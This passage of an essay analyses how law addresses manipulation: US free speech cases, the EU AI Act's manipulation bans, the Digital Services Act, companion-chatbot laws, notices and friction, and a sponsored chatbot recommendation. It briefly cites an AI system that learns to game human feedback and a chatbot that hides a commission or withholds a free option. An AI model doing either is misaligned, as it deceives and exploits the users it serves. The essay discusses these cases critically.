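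Free speech is a more serious obstacle, at least in the United States. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected an obscene parody that made a well-known preacher look ridiculous without giving readers any reason to think less of him. The Court rejected "outrageousness" as a test because jurors could use it to punish views they disliked. A test of manipulativeness would be open to the same abuse, especially if a government applied it to its opponents' campaigns.

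Advertisers have less protection, and governments may ban advertisements that are false or misleading. But the face cream advertisement is true, and people object to the use of private information to time it. American courts may protect that use too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. A law that limited the use of such records for nearly every purpose would be more likely to be upheld, because it wouldn't single out marketing.

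The free speech objection is much weaker against rules about charges and buttons. A company that must let customers cancel in one click can still say whatever it likes to them.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU chose a general standard for AI. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems, and Article 5(1)(b) has prohibited systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The European Commission explained how it reads both bans in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It says that they protect autonomy and are meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would agree with that aim, but the legal conditions differ from theirs. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to establish four things about a system:

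1. **Technique.** It uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. **Distortion.** The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
3. **Impaired decision.** It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

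The Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques. Under *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a technique can qualify even if people are aware of it, provided they can't control or resist it. Unlike the hidden-influence account, then, the law doesn't require the influence to be hidden. It could apply to a companion app that openly makes a dependent user feel guilty for leaving.

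The law also requires less intent. Although it uses the word "purposefully", the Commission holds that a system can use manipulative techniques without any human intending it to. One of its examples is a system that learns to game human feedback, much as the booking chatbot learned to talk about the weather. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

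This is a bold reading, because "purposefully" normally implies that somebody had a purpose. The Commission answers that a technique can "objectively aim" to control people. But the law firm DLA Piper, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), points out that the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, since breaking them carries the Act's highest fines.

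The law is stricter than the moral account on the second and third conditions. A furniture shop that plays on a man's worries may manipulate him even if he would have bought the same sofa anyway. The Act requires that people be at least likely to decide differently, though authorities don't have to prove that anyone did. They normally ask how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets, which is close to Susser and colleagues' question about what a reasonable person should expect. The Commission also says that an informed decision requires knowing how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. If so, hiding an influence can itself impair a decision, though the Act still requires the impairment to be substantial.

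The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the cases that trouble philosophers. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. A wellness chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water could meet the requirement. A music service that matches songs to people's moods would not, as long as it avoids playing them too many gloomy ones. The list does not include losing part of the authorship of a decision, so the brother whose sister saved him from a ruinous loan would have no case even if she had used an AI system.

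Article 5(1)(b) covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Authorities don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people may already be less able to make one. The Commission says temporary unemployment may count as such a situation but loneliness doesn't, so a lonely adult would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

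The girl with the face cream is fourteen, so her age brings her within the ban in Article 5(1)(b) if an AI system exploited her insecurity. The ban wouldn't apply to a single sale, because one jar of cream does her no significant harm. But it might apply to the whole pattern if the system approaches her whenever she is unhappy and keeps her coming back. The Commission counts anxiety, body dissatisfaction and eating disorders as serious harms, and accepts that harm can build up over time.

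| What must be true? | Hidden influence (Georgetown paper) | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is unaware of the influence | Yes | Not if she can't resist it | No |
| Somebody intends it | Yes | No, on the Commission's reading | No |
| It exploits a weakness | No | Not always | Yes, one due to age, disability or social or economic situation |
| It changes what people do | No | Yes, or is likely to | Yes, or is likely to |
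| It causes significant harm | No | Yes, or is likely to | Yes, or is likely to |

National authorities enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, even if it didn't affect them. This matters for hidden influence because a researcher or former employee is more likely to discover it than the person being influenced.

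### Platforms and companion chatbots

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. The ban applies even where there is no significant harm or use of AI. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because users could mistake the blue checkmarks it sold for proof that it had verified an account. But the article applies only to platforms, and not to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. The Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act to fill gaps in consumer law, and in 2025 it consulted the public on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation.

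Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and also requires companies to suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know are minors. These rules may protect people in a crisis, but they don't require a company to reveal what it has trained or instructed its chatbot to get users to do.

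### Less data and less personalisation

Susser and colleagues recommend less surveillance, more suspicion of personalisation, and more awareness. They borrow the argument for less surveillance from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who calls data the "fuel" of online manipulation. A company that knows less about people's weaknesses has fewer chances to exploit them.

Two other rules in the Digital Services Act show how useful this approach can be. Platforms may not show minors advertisements based on profiling, and may not use profiles built on health data to show advertisements to anyone. The first rule would stop the face cream advertisement if a platform used the girl's behaviour to select her, and the second would stop a psychiatrist from targeting people whose behaviour suggests depression. An authority could enforce either rule without having to decide whether the advertisement was manipulative,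 what the advertiser intended, or whether it harmed anyone.

Such rules also block harmless advertisements, like one for a novel that a fifteen-year-old would love. They don't prevent manipulation that doesn't need a profile. An advertisement disguised as a news story works on people the advertiser knows nothing about, and people often tell a chatbot about their troubles without being asked.

Companies usually defend data collection by saying that it lets them personalise their services. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2019 that people want relevant advertisements and that Facebook therefore has to understand their interests. Susser and colleagues reply that personalisation also has risks, such as prices and work schedules that companies adjust to each person. They want people to stop accepting it as a sufficient reason for collecting data. This is reasonable, but personalisation can also be useful,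 as when a language course adapts to a student's mistakes. It helps to ask whether the company would willingly show the user which fact about her it had used. The language school would, but an advertiser who had noticed that she was upset probably would not.

They add that people tolerate more interference in some parts of life than in others. Americans accept a good deal of it from shops but less in elections, so a rule that suits shopping may not suit elections.

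### Why a bare notice does not restore authorship

Susser and colleagues think it is harder than it sounds to remedy hidden manipulation by telling people about it. A person would have to know who was trying to influence her, by what means and why. Nissenbaum calls the difficulty the "transparency paradox". A short notice leaves out what people need to know, and hardly anyone reads a complete one.

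A notice may not help people even if they read it. Suppose the girl sees the words "We personalise the advertisements you see". She still does not know that this advertisement appeared because she deleted a photograph. Unless she can connect the influence with the decision she is making, she cannot take it into account and can only distrust every advertisement equally.

A more specific notice could read, "You are seeing this because you just deleted a photo of yourself." That would give her the missing fact, and few companies would dare to display it. But she would be reading it when she felt worst, and the recovering alcoholic's experience shows that knowing about an influence isn't always enough to resist it. A specific notice is more useful with a button that switches such advertisements off.

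Notices also shift responsibility from the company to the user. A company that has published one can say that it hid nothing and that the user chose to continue. If a court accepted this defense, the company would escape the charge of manipulation without giving her any more control over her decision. Susser and colleagues therefore want people to have tools for managing a digital environment built to influence them, as well as information about it.

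### Slowing people down

Frischmann prefers to change the design. In a 2023 article, he and Susan Benesch argue for "friction-in-design" regulation, which would require companies to slow users down at certain points. American courts let a city limit the time, place and manner of a demonstration, as long as the limits don't depend on its message. Frischmann and Benesch think the same principle could justify rules that slow users down online, which would largely avoid the free speech objection.

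Some companies have tried friction voluntarily. In 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if many people had already forwarded it, and reported that the number of such messages fell by 70 per cent. Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, and reported that people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the question. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and people who opened an article may not have read it.

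An app could add friction to keep users from agreeing by reflex. For example, a user might have to pick which of three statements describes what the company will do with her data before the "I agree" button works. If people still agreed to ruinous terms as readily as before, the friction would only waste their time.

Such pauses take time even when they work. Someone who faced twenty ten-second pauses a day would spend about twenty hours a year on them. The burden would be heavier for people who read slowly or have trouble using a screen. People also learn to ignore interruptions. European websites constantly ask visitors to accept cookies, and many visitors click whatever makes the question disappear, which is the habit that worries Frischmann.

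Manipulative companies also often use friction. Amazon's four-page procedure for cancelling Prime slowed customers down very effectively. Regulators therefore need to specify where friction belongs. A sensible rule would put it before commitments that are expensive or hard to undo, and never in the way of someone who wants to leave. Often it would be better to let people change their minds afterwards. EU consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days, which gives them time to think without slowing down those who are happy with what they bought.

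### A sponsored recommendation

Sam, the unemployed man, used a free chatbot that recommended a CV-writing service without disclosing that the chatbot's maker earned a commission. Suppose the service charges a modest monthly fee.

On the hidden-influence account, the maker has manipulated Sam. If there is a right against manipulation, the maker has also wronged him, even if this is the best service he could have found. Sam hasn't waived the right, because he doesn't know about the influence.

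The AI Act almost certainly doesn't apply. An authority could plausibly call the technique deceptive, since Sam takes the chatbot for an impartial adviser, and might show that people like him would often choose differently if they knew about the payment. But a modest fee is not significant harm, and the Commission requires the harm to be significant for each person, so the maker's many other customers don't change the result. Sam's unemployment might bring him within Article 5(1)(b), but that ban also requires significant harm. If a lender were paying for the recommendation and Sam took out a loan he could never repay, the result could be different, even though the maker would have hidden the same thing.

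Consumer law suits Sam's case better. EU rules on unfair commercial practices require businesses to disclose their commercial intent if it isn't obvious and hiding it is likely to affect what people buy. Recital 29 confirms that these rules apply whether or not a company uses AI. In the United States, the FTC can treat an undisclosed payment for a recommendation as deceptive. Neither the EU rules nor the FTC requires Sam to show that he lost any autonomy or suffered significant harm.

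If the maker labels the recommendation "Sponsored", that may well satisfy consumer law. Sam can then discount the chatbot's advice as he would a salesman's, provided he notices the label and understands it. But if the maker has also set the chatbot never to mention a free service that does the same job, the chatbot is still manipulating him, because he doesn't know it is withholding a better option.
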